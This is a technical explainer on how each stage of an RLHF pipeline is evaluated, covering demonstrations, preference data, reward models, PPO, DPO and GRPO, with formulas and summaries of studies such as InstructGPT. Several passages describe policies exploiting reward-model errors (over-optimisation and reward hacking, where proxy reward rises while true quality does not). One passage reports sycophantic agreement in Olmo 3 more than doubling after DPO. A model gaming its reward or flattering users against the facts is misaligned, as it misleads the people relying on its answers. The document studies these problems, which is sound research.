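# Evaluating demonstrations, preference data, reward models and optimised policies separately in RLHF

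## The stages of an RLHF pipeline and what is scored at each

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, but a model that does this well may still ignore an instruction or invent facts. Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary request, so RLHF uses a score learned from human comparisons instead. People write example answers and compare sampled ones. Developers fit a second model to the comparisons so that it can score any response, then adjust the language model until its responses score highly. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later to summarise text.

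Developers can evaluate four products of the pipeline: the demonstrations, the preference data, the reward model and the optimised policy. Each has a customary score based on its own prompts, responses and judges, so how well a good score on one predicts the quality of the next is an empirical question. The usual historical example is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 whose training Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

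### One prompt through the pipeline

Among the sample prompts that Ouyang and colleagues print is a request for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for one's career. Suppose a labeler, a person whom the developers pay to write, compare or rate responses, answers it with five short, concrete suggestions. The prompt and the answer together form a demonstration. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model to reproduce demonstrations. For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y made up of tokens y₁ to y_T, the loss is

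L_SFT = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π is the probability that the model gives to the labeler's next token, given the prompt and everything the labeler wrote before it. A probability of 0.5 on that token adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.05 adds 3.0. The loss is low when the model would have written what the labeler wrote. A different answer of equal quality earns no credit. InstructGPT's SFT dataset held about 13,000 training prompts.

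The fine-tuned model can now produce several responses of its own to the career prompt. Suppose response A gives five usable ideas, and response B gives three and then rambles. A labeler marks A as better, and the two responses with that label make a preference pair. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. The 33,000 prompts in this second dataset therefore produced roughly ten times as many pairs.

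The developers use these pairs to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer outputs one number, r(x, y), for a prompt and a response. The Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference of 0.8 gives 0.69. The difference in scores is thus the logarithm of the odds that a labeler will prefer A. Training minimises

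L_RM = − log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

averaged over the pairs, where y_w is the response that the labeler preferred and y_l the other. In the example the loss is 0.37, and it would have been 1.17 had the labeler chosen B. One can test the implied probabilities as well as the order. A reward model has good calibration if, among all the pairs to which it assigns 69%, labelers choose the favoured response about 69% of the time.

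The reward model's loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change it. Ouyang and colleagues chose the constant so that the labelers' demonstrations had an average score of zero. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt would also leave the loss unchanged. The comparisons therefore constrain the order of answers to the career prompt, but they do not directly establish whether a good answer to it should score higher than a good answer to a coding question.

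In the last step the language model becomes the policy, the usual term in reinforcement learning for whatever chooses the actions; here it is a distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy generates a fresh response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. The quantity that PPO maximises is

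E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x) ) ]

where E denotes the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses, and π_SFT is the fine-tuned model. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model. Averaged over the policy's responses, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets its price. Suppose β is 0.1 and the policy has become twenty times as likely as the fine-tuned model to give response A. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the penalty is 0.3 and A's reward of 1.2 counts as 0.9.

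InstructGPT's third dataset held about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. Training ran for 256,000 episodes of one prompt and one response each, and the reward model, rather than labelers, scored the responses. Developers can repeat the cycle by collecting new comparisons on the current policy and retraining the reward model, though Ouyang and colleagues took most of their comparisons from supervised models and only some from PPO models. The released version also mixed in updates on ordinary pretraining text, because PPO training had lowered scores on public NLP benchmarks.

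### What each score measures

| Object | Usual score | Prompts and responses | Whose judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Loss of the fine-tuned model on held-out demonstrations; sometimes a direct quality rating | New prompts from the demonstration set, with the written answers | The people who wrote or rated the answers |
| Preference data | Rate at which labelers agree with one another | Sampled responses to the same prompt, mostly from fine-tuned models | Labelers working under one set of instructions |
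| Reward model | Ranking accuracy: the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response scores higher | Pairs from the same models as the training pairs | The labelers who supplied the labels |
| Policy | Average reward during training; win rate afterwards | The policy's own responses, to training prompts and then to new ones | The reward model, then labelers or an AI judge |

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a model's response to a baseline's. Ouyang and colleagues used their largest fine-tuned model, with 175 billion parameters, as the baseline, and InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time. The judges were contractors from the same operation that had produced the training data. They included a team of about 40 people and a separate group who had labelled nothing for training. The contractors' judgments partly reflected the researchers' own, because Ouyang and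 colleagues screened applicants by how often their rankings matched the researchers' (with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement) and by how the researchers rated their trial demonstrations (with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7).

The source and length of the prompts changed from stage to stage. Labelers wrote 11,295 of the 12,725 training prompts for SFT, but only 6,623 of the 33,207 for the reward model and none of the 31,144 for PPO, all of which came from customers. The SFT count is somewhat inflated because the team built many items from one instruction by swapping the worked examples inside it. Average prompt length fell from 408 tokens for SFT to 199 for the reward model and 166 for PPO, and was 115 in the final test set. The team split each dataset by user, so no test user's prompts appeared in training. This guards against memorisation but does not make the SFT prompts resemble the ones on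 which labelers judged the final model.

### Objective mismatch

Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call this problem objective mismatch, a term they borrowed from model-based reinforcement learning. In that field, an agent learns a model of how its environment behaves and then uses it to plan, but the model with the most accurate predictions does not necessarily lead to the best control. Engineers there can at least check the result against a true reward from the environment, which RLHF lacks.

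Their central claim is that reward model training, policy training and final evaluation are "numerically decoupled". In the formulas above, training the reward model lowers a loss on a fixed set of pairs, and that loss does not depend on the policy that will later use the scores. Training the policy raises those scores on its own responses, but the objective does not include the reward model's accuracy on those responses. Neither formula includes the final evaluation, whether it is a win rate, a benchmark or an AI judge. An improvement in one number therefore does not imply an improvement in another. Developers who expect it to are assuming that a rising reward means an improving model, that the evaluations cover what people will use the model for, and that a model which predicts preferences well is also a suitable target for optimisation.

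Lambert and Calandra then consider the components in pairs. They suspect that common practice worsens the mismatch between reward model and policy, because teams use computation to search for stable runs in which reward climbs, and the reward model that is easiest to optimise may not be the one that best tracks quality. On the link between reward model and evaluation, they point out that ranking accuracy on held-out pairs usually peaks at 60–75%, and that nobody had established how much of the remainder was disagreement among labelers and how much was error. They regard the link between policy training and evaluation as the smallest contributor to the mismatch, but the easiest place to see it. In InstructGPT, for example, PPO raised labelers' preference for the model but lowered its results on several public benchmarks, including the reading-comprehension tests SQuAD and DROP. The team therefore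 mixed in pretraining text, which reversed most of the decline without reducing labelers' preference.

*The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and reports no new experiment. Part of its evidence is anecdotal, such as the Llama 2 chat model's refusal to explain how to "kill" a Linux process. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert writes that such cases also reflected system prompts and the developers' guidelines for the data, and that blaming the training method alone is inaccurate. Decoupled scores can still be related, and in InstructGPT they moved together to a useful degree. Labelers preferred the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model to GPT-3 and the PPO model to the SFT model, and the team chose its SFT checkpoints by reward model score because that predicted human preference better than validation loss did. *The Alignment Ceiling* does establish that someone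 has to measure the relation between the scores each time.

Measurement requires keeping the components of an RLHF pipeline separate. Lambert and Calandra warn that these components can contaminate one another, and their warning applies to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues used reward model scores to select the instructions prepended to GPT-3's prompts and the checkpoints of baseline models trained on public datasets. These choices were reasonable and arguably helped the baselines, but they meant that the reward model had already influenced several of the systems that labelers later compared.

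### How a good score fails to carry over

A reward model's ranking accuracy may not hold during policy training, most simply because the distribution of responses changes. The accuracy is measured on responses from the fine-tuned model, but the reward model is then used to score on-policy responses, those sampled from the policy currently in training. As training proceeds, these look less like the responses in the test pairs. An accuracy of 70% on the old responses does not guarantee 70% on the new ones, and the shift would matter even if the policy had changed in an arbitrary direction.

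A score may also fail because the next stage has a different target. InstructGPT's labelers prioritised helpfulness to the user when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Even a reward model that reproduced every training label would have pushed the policy towards priorities that the final judges had instructions to reject in some cases. What the prompt writers wanted is a further target. Labelers had to guess this from the text, and Ouyang and colleagues concede that they may have guessed wrong. Some questions also have answers that do not depend on anyone's preference. An answer key, a test suite, an expert ruling or a measured event can settle these questions, and may contradict labelers who all agree.

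The optimiser's selection of errors is harder to see, because it can do damage even when the responses and the target stay the same. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from a model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose that sixteen responses are equally good, and that the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 1.8 above the average, although the response that earned it is no better than the others. The reward model is unbiased, but choosing the highest score selects its largest positive error. PPO applies the same pressure over many thousands of updates and can move the policy towards whatever kind of response the reward model overrates. The score being optimised is usually called the proxy reward, and the better measure of quality that it stands in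 for is called the gold reward. Over-optimisation occurs when the proxy reward keeps rising after the gold reward has stopped improving. Lambert lists several possible origins for the errors, including a reward model that cannot represent people's preferences and one that has overfitted its training pairs, but leaves open which of them produce which failures.

### Current pipelines

Developers have since replaced much of the human labour in InstructGPT's design, and in places the reward model too. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest public record in *Olmo 3*. They released the data and checkpoints for every training stage of a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. Their main recipe is SFT, then direct preference optimisation (DPO), then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

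DPO trains the policy directly on preference pairs. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss but replaces r(x, y) with β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), where π_ref is the model at the start of this stage, so the policy's own probabilities serve as the reward. There is therefore no separate reward model to test before optimisation begins. DPO also generates no new answers during training (*Large Language Models*, 2026, an overview for engineers), so it learns only from a fixed set of responses. Lambert and Calandra acknowledge that DPO ties reward and policy together, but they observe that choosing preference data and evaluating the result remain problems.

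The labels have changed as well. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), Olmo 3's preference data include 125,000 pairs labelled with the help of a GPT model as judge and another 125,000 labelled without any judge. In the second set, the response from a 32-billion-parameter model is preferred to the one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, on the presumption that the larger model answers better, so agreement between labelers is not a meaningful measure for these pairs. The same paper found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement (siding with the user regardless of the facts) more than doubled after DPO and stayed high through the subsequent reinforcement learning. Ettinger and colleagues had reported gains at each stage of their reasoning models on a suite mostly covering mathematics,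 coding, knowledge and instruction-following. Both findings can be true, because scores on such a suite can improve while a behaviour it does not measure gets worse.

A verifiable reward comes from a check rather than a learned reward model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the check as a deterministic, rule-based verifier, such as one that compares a mathematical answer with the key. Because no reward model is fitted to preferences, the policy can't exploit errors in that fit, but a response may still pass the check without doing what the designers wanted. Learned rewards are still used. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's report on an open model, describes reinforcement learning across 21 environments, then a stage on software tasks in which tests of the code determine a pass-or-fail reward, and then a separate RLHF stage. The reward model in that last stage is a large language model that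 the developers trained on human preference data and steer with written principles. They found that training on a single environment caused severe regressions on other benchmarks, so improvement in one environment can fail to carry over to other tasks even when a program computes the reward.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a pipeline for the successor that starts with demonstrations written by other language models and filtered by automatic checks, then trains with verifiable rewards, and then merges the abilities of specialist teacher models into one model. The developers also warn that very long SFT stages can reduce how much a model later gains from reinforcement learning. The KL penalty is now optional too. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports runs on that model with no penalty and no further SFT, one of which raised its score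 on the software-engineering benchmark SWE-bench Pro V2 from 86.9% to 92.1%. Each run used a single dataset, because results from the usual mixtures show only the combined effect of their parts.

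## Testing demonstrations and the fine-tuned model

After supervised fine-tuning, developers need to test both the demonstrations and the model trained on them. They often judge both by one number, usually the model's accuracy on a benchmark or its loss on held-out demonstrations. If the number is poor, they cannot tell from it whether the examples or the training run were at fault. If it is good, the model may still gain little from the reinforcement learning (RL) that follows. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) therefore recommends judging a checkpoint, a saved state of the model during training, by its potential after further training as well as its immediate accuracy.

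### Checking the demonstrations

Where a prompt has a definite answer, a program can check whether a demonstration is correct. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) sampled solutions to logic puzzles from an 8-billion-parameter model and kept about 100,000 whose final answers passed a verifier. Such a filter still admits solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Open-ended prompts have no verifier, and the InstructGPT team relied heavily on its choice of writers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, candidates in the team's screening test wrote trial demonstrations for a small set of sensitive prompts. The ratings of these demonstrations therefore measured only how well each person handled a few difficult cases before writing any of the dataset. Measuring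 the dataset itself would require a second group of labelers to rate a random sample of the finished demonstrations without knowing who wrote them.

Coverage is the degree to which the demonstrations resemble what users ask for. About 57% of InstructGPT's customer prompts called for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. Labelers preferred the FLAN model to the SFT baseline 29.8% of the time and the T0 model 26.8% of the time, although the baseline had learned from far fewer examples. They attribute this to the limited variety of inputs in public datasets and to the mix of tasks, which favours those that can be scored automatically. The comparison doesn't isolate coverage,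 because the datasets also differ in who wrote the answers and how.

The number of examples in a dataset is a poor measure of its diversity. The InstructGPT team removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt and accepted at most 200 from any one customer. Rules like these catch near-copies but would miss a thousand differently worded requests for the same sort of email. The answers need a separate check, because a dataset with varied questions can still contain only short solutions or only one solution method.

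A demonstration should also be better than what the model already writes. Labelers can test this by comparing each demonstration with a new response from the current model, without knowing which is which. If they prefer the model's response half the time, training on the demonstrations can change the model's style but adds little quality. A reward model can make a similar comparison with less labeler time. InstructGPT's reward model gives demonstrations an average score of zero, so if the policy's responses to the same prompts average above zero, the reward model scores them higher than the demonstrations, though errors in the reward model can distort this result.

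Some demonstrations are better than the model's own work but too unlike it to help. Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the model that wrote the demonstrations usually follows step A with steps B and C, while the model in training would almost never do so. SFT then teaches the second model what comes after A on a path that it will rarely take when it generates its own responses during RL. They weight the loss on each token by

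G_t = γ^(T−t) ∏_{j>t} π(y_j) / π_β(y_j)

where π is the model in training, π_β is the model that wrote the demonstration, each probability is conditional on the prompt and the preceding tokens, and γ is a discount factor just below one. The product runs over the tokens that come after position t, so a token loses weight when the model in training finds the rest of the demonstration implausible. Zhang and colleagues limit how far any single token can move the weight, which means that a weight becomes very small only when the mismatch continues over many tokens.

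With the same demonstrations and the same RL afterwards, this reweighting raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on a second collection of puzzles from 13.1% to 38.3%, and an 8-billion-parameter model's from 53.3% to 61.7%. These results are for Zhang and colleagues' own method, and the gain varied a good deal between models. They suggest that a demonstration's value depends partly on the model that will learn from it, which a rating of the text alone cannot measure.

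### Validation loss and checkpoint selection in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues trained their SFT models for 16 epochs, or passes through the demonstrations. The models overfitted after the first epoch, as measured by loss on held-out demonstrations. But training for more epochs raised both their reward model scores and labelers' ratings of their responses.

Held-out loss can get worse even as labelers see the model improve. Suppose that a good answer may open with either of two words, and that labelers use each half the time. A model that gives each word a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token. After more training, it gives one word 0.95 and the other 0.05. Its loss is now about 0.05 when the labeler chose the first word and 3.0 when the labeler chose the second, or 1.5 on average. The held-out loss has more than doubled, although both words are still good openings. If the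 same training has made the model better at following instructions, labelers will notice that improvement despite the higher loss.

The team's decision to choose the final SFT checkpoints by reward model score was therefore sensible, but it made the evaluations of the two stages depend on each other. The reward model had learned mostly from SFT models' responses, and the team then used it to decide which SFT model to keep. If the reward model overrated some habit, such as a confident tone, the selection would favour checkpoints with that habit, and their high scores would hide the fault in both models. The winning checkpoint's reward also slightly overestimates its quality, just as the highest-scoring of sixteen equally good responses appears better than average. This inflation was probably small because there were only a few learning rates and training lengths to choose from. Fresh human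 ratings, or a second reward model trained on separate comparisons, would give an independent check.

The team started PPO from separate models, not from the checkpoints that the reward model had helped to select. They trained these models for only 2 epochs, mixed 10% pretraining text into the demonstrations because this helped PPO, and picked the learning rate that gave low losses on held-out demonstrations and held-out pretraining text. The 16-epoch models, which the reward model had helped to select, served as baselines in the labelers' comparisons. If selecting by reward had any effect, it would have strengthened the baseline and made InstructGPT's win rate harder to achieve. The team therefore used different fine-tuned models as the finished product and as the starting point for PPO, and chose them by different criteria.

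### Pass@k

Benchmark accuracy is usually pass@1, the probability that a single sampled response is correct. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled responses is correct, averaged over the problems in the benchmark. If a model gives n responses to a problem and c of them are correct, an unbiased estimate for any k up to n is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. The fraction is the chance that k responses, drawn at random from the n, include no correct one. A problem with four correct responses out of 256 counts for 1.6% in pass@1 but for about 69% in pass@64.

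Two models can have the same pass@1 for different reasons. Suppose a benchmark has ten problems, and model A always solves two of them and never solves the other eight. Its pass@1 and pass@64 are both 20%. Model B solves each problem one time in five. Its pass@1 is also 20%, but the chance that it fails the same problem 64 times in a row is 0.8⁶⁴, less than one in a million, so its pass@64 is almost 100%.

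The difference affects how much each model can learn from RL. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the usual algorithm in the experiments below, samples a group of responses to each prompt, checks them, and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. When the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, none scores above the average, so the prompt contributes no reward signal. Model A produces only such groups. With groups of 16, model B gets at least one response right about 97% of the time and almost never gets all 16 right, so it can learn from nearly every prompt. Pass@64 can still overstate a model's ability when a problem has few possible answers, because a model can easily guess correctly at least once in 64 attempts.

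### Accuracy after SFT as a predictor of accuracy after RL

Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested the common assumption that the best SFT model will also be the best model after RL. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They varied the demonstrations and the number of epochs, applied the same GRPO procedure to the models they compared, with rewards based on checking final answers, and measured accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks. In one setting, with Llama 3 8B as the base, accuracy after SFT explained 43% of the variance in accuracy after RL (a correlation of about 0.66). A much better SFT model will usually stay ahead, but a developer who uses SFT accuracy to choose between close candidates can easily pick the wrong one.

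Repeated examples were one reason that SFT results were a poor guide to performance after RL. Training for eight epochs on the same examples took four times the computation of two epochs and gave a better model after SFT, but a visibly worse one after RL. After SFT, a model trained on varied, unrepeated examples scored 5 points lower on the MATH-500 benchmark than one trained on repeated examples, but after RL it scored 5.94 points higher. Kang and colleagues do not conclude that repetition is always harmful, because for a fixed amount of SFT, two passes through half the examples usually gave better results than one pass through all of them, both before and after RL.

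Short examples also produced misleading early gains. When the team trained only on the shortest solutions in a dataset, accuracy rose faster than with a random selection, probably because short solutions were closer to what the model already wrote. After RL, however, these models finished well behind those trained on the random selection. Short examples may still be useful in a mixture, since the best final result for Qwen3-4B, a smaller base model, came from combining the 10,000 longest and the 10,000 shortest. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a related result for the style of reasoning. Models fine-tuned on long worked reasoning gained more than 3 points on MATH-500 from RL, whereas those fine-tuned on short reasoning gained almost nothing.

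Kang and colleagues then found two better predictors, loss on held-out demonstrations and pass@64. The table gives Spearman rank correlations between predicted and actual accuracy after RL. A value of 1 means the predictor put the models in exactly the right order.

| What varied in SFT | Base model | Fine-tuned models | Pass@1 | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama 3 8B | 16 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
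| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral NeMo 12B | 10 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 17 | 0.69 | Not applicable | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 12 | 0.70 | Not applicable | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is useful only within a single dataset, so it cannot be used to compare models trained on different selections of data. A model fine-tuned on short solutions will have a high loss on a validation set of long ones simply because they differ from its training data.

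The usefulness of held-out loss is compatible with the experience with InstructGPT. Both the InstructGPT team and Kang and colleagues saw the loss rise with further epochs while the model's current performance improved. Kang and colleagues also found that the rise came with smaller gains in the RL stage. On this reading, held-out loss indicates fairly well how much a model can still improve, but is a poor measure of how good it is now. That would also fit the InstructGPT team's use of 2 epochs for the policy's starting point and 16 for the standalone model.

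Each correlation in the table is based on 10 to 17 fine-tuned models. For Llama 3, the figures in the third row are averages over three groups with different training budgets, each with about six models. Predictions of the models' scores were less stable than predictions of their ranking. For Mistral with varying examples and epochs, pass@64 explained 57% of the variance in models not used to fit the prediction, with a standard error of 32 points. Kang and colleagues also left Qwen3-4B out of these calculations. Its SFT accuracy rose substantially with more demonstrations, but its accuracy after RL barely changed or fell below what RL achieved directly on the base model. The good results for pass@64 therefore come from the two base models for which SFT clearly affected accuracy after RL.

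Zhang and colleagues kept the demonstrations fixed and changed the loss function, for example by training only on tokens to which the model already gave a high probability, or only on those to which it gave a low one. They generated new logic puzzles so that no model could have seen the test problems in pretraining. Across 19 models, the ranking of the methods changed considerably during RL. For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the method that scored best after SFT scored worst after RL. Pass@k at large k did not always preserve the ranking either, so it is probably most reliable for comparing models trained with the same method on different data.

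Other experiments suggest that reversals are less common when the starting models are far apart. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the gap between two SFT models on a competition mathematics test shrank from 6.6 points to 1.6 after the same RL. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) likewise found that RL narrowed the gap between base models but rarely reversed their order. When RL narrows gaps this much, small initial advantages are worth very little, even if large ones survive.

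The right amount of SFT seems to depend on the task. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate screens, with one to five epochs of SFT before RL. The one-epoch model began RL with the lowest reward and ended with the highest. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that too little SFT hurt RL on a task that required a model to combine separately learned skills. RL did poorly after 1,000 steps of SFT and far better after 2,000, although the SFT model's own accuracy had improved only moderately. The results peaked at about 3,000 steps, without a serious decline afterwards. In both experiments, the score at the start of RL poorly predicted the score at the end.

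A common explanation for the harm from too much SFT is overconfidence. If a model gives nearly all the probability to one continuation, its sampled responses are almost identical and RL has few alternatives to compare. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) found over-confident token distributions in models after excessive SFT, and these models gained less from RL despite having larger gradients. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced an SFT method that keeps the distribution more spread out. Once RL began, models trained this way eventually overtook those trained with standard SFT. Measuring the spread of a model's responses takes little effort, and the result is worth recording alongside the model's accuracy.

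A short trial of RL is an alternative to these predictors, but it can also mislead. Kang and colleagues warn that the model that improves fastest early on may not finish first, and the screen-navigation agents that started with the lowest reward would have looked unpromising at first. Kang and colleagues suggest doing full RL runs on a few SFT models, fitting a line from pass@64 or held-out loss to the final score, and using that fit to predict the scores of the remaining candidates. Even this takes considerable compute, since each of their runs took up to five days on eight GPUs.

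### Corrupted demonstrations

If accuracy after SFT is only a moderate predictor, developers might ask how correct the demonstrations need to be. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, tested this by deliberately adding errors to them. They used OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with worked solutions. They collected 601 wrong solutions from a preliminary RL run and identified six common types of error, such as a miscalculation, a missing step or a number that appears nowhere in the problem. A program then inserted one of these errors into a correct solution and recalculated everything after it.

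Misra and colleagues varied the type of error, its position (the first or the last equation), the share of corrupted examples (from 10% to 100%), and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. Together with the uncorrupted dataset, this gave 6 × 2 × 10 × 3 + 1 = 361 settings. For each setting, they fine-tuned the model and then ran GRPO on the full set of problems with correct answers.

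Accuracy after SFT fell from 43.61% with correct demonstrations to an average of 13.80% when every demonstration was corrupt. (Figures from this experiment are pass@2 unless marked.) After GRPO, accuracy was close to 60% at every level of corruption. The worst single setting after SFT was 43.57 points below the uncorrupted model and solved almost nothing, while the worst after GRPO was only 1.83 points below the uncorrupted model at that stage. Correlations between pass@k before and after GRPO were between −0.06 and 0.00 for every k from 1 to 32.

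The correlation is the weakest part of this evidence. A correlation can be high only if the final scores differ by more than chance, and here they hardly differed. Suppose the real differences between settings had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and random variation between runs had a standard deviation of 1 point. Even if accuracy after SFT predicted the real differences perfectly, the observed correlation would be about 0.1. The size of the effect is more informative, because the range of scores shrank from more than 40 points after SFT to less than two points after RL. In this experiment, the correctness of the demonstrations therefore made very little difference to the final accuracy.

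The choice of demonstrations can still affect the final score. All 361 settings used the same kind of problem and the same layout, and the score changed a lot when Misra and colleagues varied these. GRPO reached 35.00% without any SFT, 60.71% after SFT on the full set of correct solutions, and 69.30% after SFT on just eight three-line additions, all of them wrong. The model could therefore score more than 60%, and something that the 361 settings had in common, perhaps the amount of training or the fixed style of solution, kept them all near that figure.

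Misra and colleagues conclude that SFT teaches the form of a solution and RL teaches the reasoning. Their scoring gives some support to the claim about SFT, because answers counted only in an exact format and the model without SFT formatted its solutions poorly. At pass@32 that model solved 80.1% of the problems, and the other models' lead shrank to less than ten points. The most harmful corruption during SFT also affected only the final answer. Correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer lowered accuracy more than wrong reasoning followed by a wrong answer, and wrong reasoning followed by the right answer lowered it least. A model that has learned to contradict its own working in the final line will score close to zero, but training against an answer key can presumably correct that habit quickly. Because the evaluation checked only final answers, it could not establish whether the reasoning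 had become sound.

Eight wrong additions led to 69.30%, while eight correct ones led to 60.93%. Wrong additions are unlikely to be eight points more useful than correct ones, so chance probably has a large influence on results from datasets this small.

Misra and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one small model on one dataset. GSM8K is easy enough for even this model to find some correct answers by sampling, as its pass@32 indicates. On harder problems, a badly fine-tuned model might find none, leaving GRPO with nothing to reinforce. Larger models may benefit less from SFT. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), which studied models that reason about images, found that the benefit of SFT before RL shrank as the base model grew stronger, to below 1% for a 7-billion-parameter model. That finding is about the benefit of good SFT, so it doesn't show how well a large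 model would recover from bad SFT.

This result differs from the correlation of 0.66 in Kang and colleagues' experiment mainly because the two teams varied different things. Kang and colleagues varied the number, length and repetition of examples, which affected how much the models could learn from RL. The other team varied only whether the examples were correct, used an answer key to supply the reward, and found no effect on how much the models could learn.

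### Learned rewards

All of these comparisons between better and worse SFT models use rewards that a program can verify. The starting point probably matters more when the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences. An answer key gives the correct reward to any response, however strange, so a policy that begins badly can recover. A learned reward model is most reliable on responses like those in its training pairs, which the fine-tuned model usually wrote. If both responses in every pair contain the same kind of mistake, the reward model cannot learn from the labels to penalise it. The KL penalty also keeps the policy near its starting point. Kang and colleagues set the penalty's coefficient to zero and Misra and colleagues set it to only 0.01, so their policies could more easily move away from what they had learned in SFT.

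A poor starting point can also make a policy more likely to exploit its reward. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) gives an example in which RL without a proper SFT stage steadily raised the reward while the success rate stayed low. It reports the same problem for RL from an early SFT checkpoint.

Experiments with learned rewards offer less direct evidence. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) ran PPO against a learned reward model with and without prior SFT, and the policy without SFT failed. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) notes that one team started RLHF successfully from a 70-billion-parameter model with a suitable prompt and no demonstrations, but did not compare it with a fine-tuned start. Both cases concern whether SFT is used at all. The InstructGPT team found that adding pretraining text to the SFT stage helped PPO, which is slightly more relevant because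 it concerns the quality of the starting point under a learned reward. Zhang and colleagues' reweighting produced large gains on instruction-following benchmarks as well as on puzzles, but they leave learned reward models to future work.

Pass@k is hard to apply in this setting because it requires a way to recognise a correct response. A developer could use best-of-n sampling, drawing 64 responses to each prompt and recording the highest reward, but choosing the highest reward also favours responses that the reward model overrates. Labelers would have to judge the selected responses before the result could measure the fine-tuned model's potential.

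A direct test would be to run the same PPO procedure from several SFT checkpoints, with one fixed reward model, and have labelers compare the final policies. The reward model would need training pairs from all the checkpoints. Otherwise it would be most accurate on responses from the checkpoint that supplied its data, and that checkpoint might win for this reason rather than because it is a better starting point.

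## Testing preference data for noise, coverage and validity

A reward model inherits the faults of the preference pairs it learns from. Before training one, developers can check whether labelers agree, whether the pairs cover the prompts the policy will receive and the kinds of response it will produce, and whether the labels reflect the quality the developers want. A dataset can pass one check and fail another. Labelers can agree on the wrong answer, and the pairs they agree on most easily may be the least like what the policy will write.

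### Agreement between labelers

Raw agreement is the share of pairs on which two labelers, working independently, prefer the same response. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, reports agreement figures that later papers often compare with their own. On comparisons between summaries from one supervised model, labelers agreed with a researcher 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points). Across the training data, labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time. For InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports 72.6% agreement among the training labelers and 77.3% among the held-out labelers, who had not taken the screening test. Screening labelers for agreement with the researchers evidently did not guarantee higher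 agreement among the labelers.

Two people tossing coins would agree on half of the pairs, so 72% is less impressive than it looks. Cohen's kappa, the most common chance-corrected coefficient, allows for this:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

where a is the observed agreement and e is the agreement that chance alone would produce, given how often each labeler uses each answer. If the first and second responses win equally often, e is 0.5, and agreement of 72.6% gives a kappa of 0.45. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

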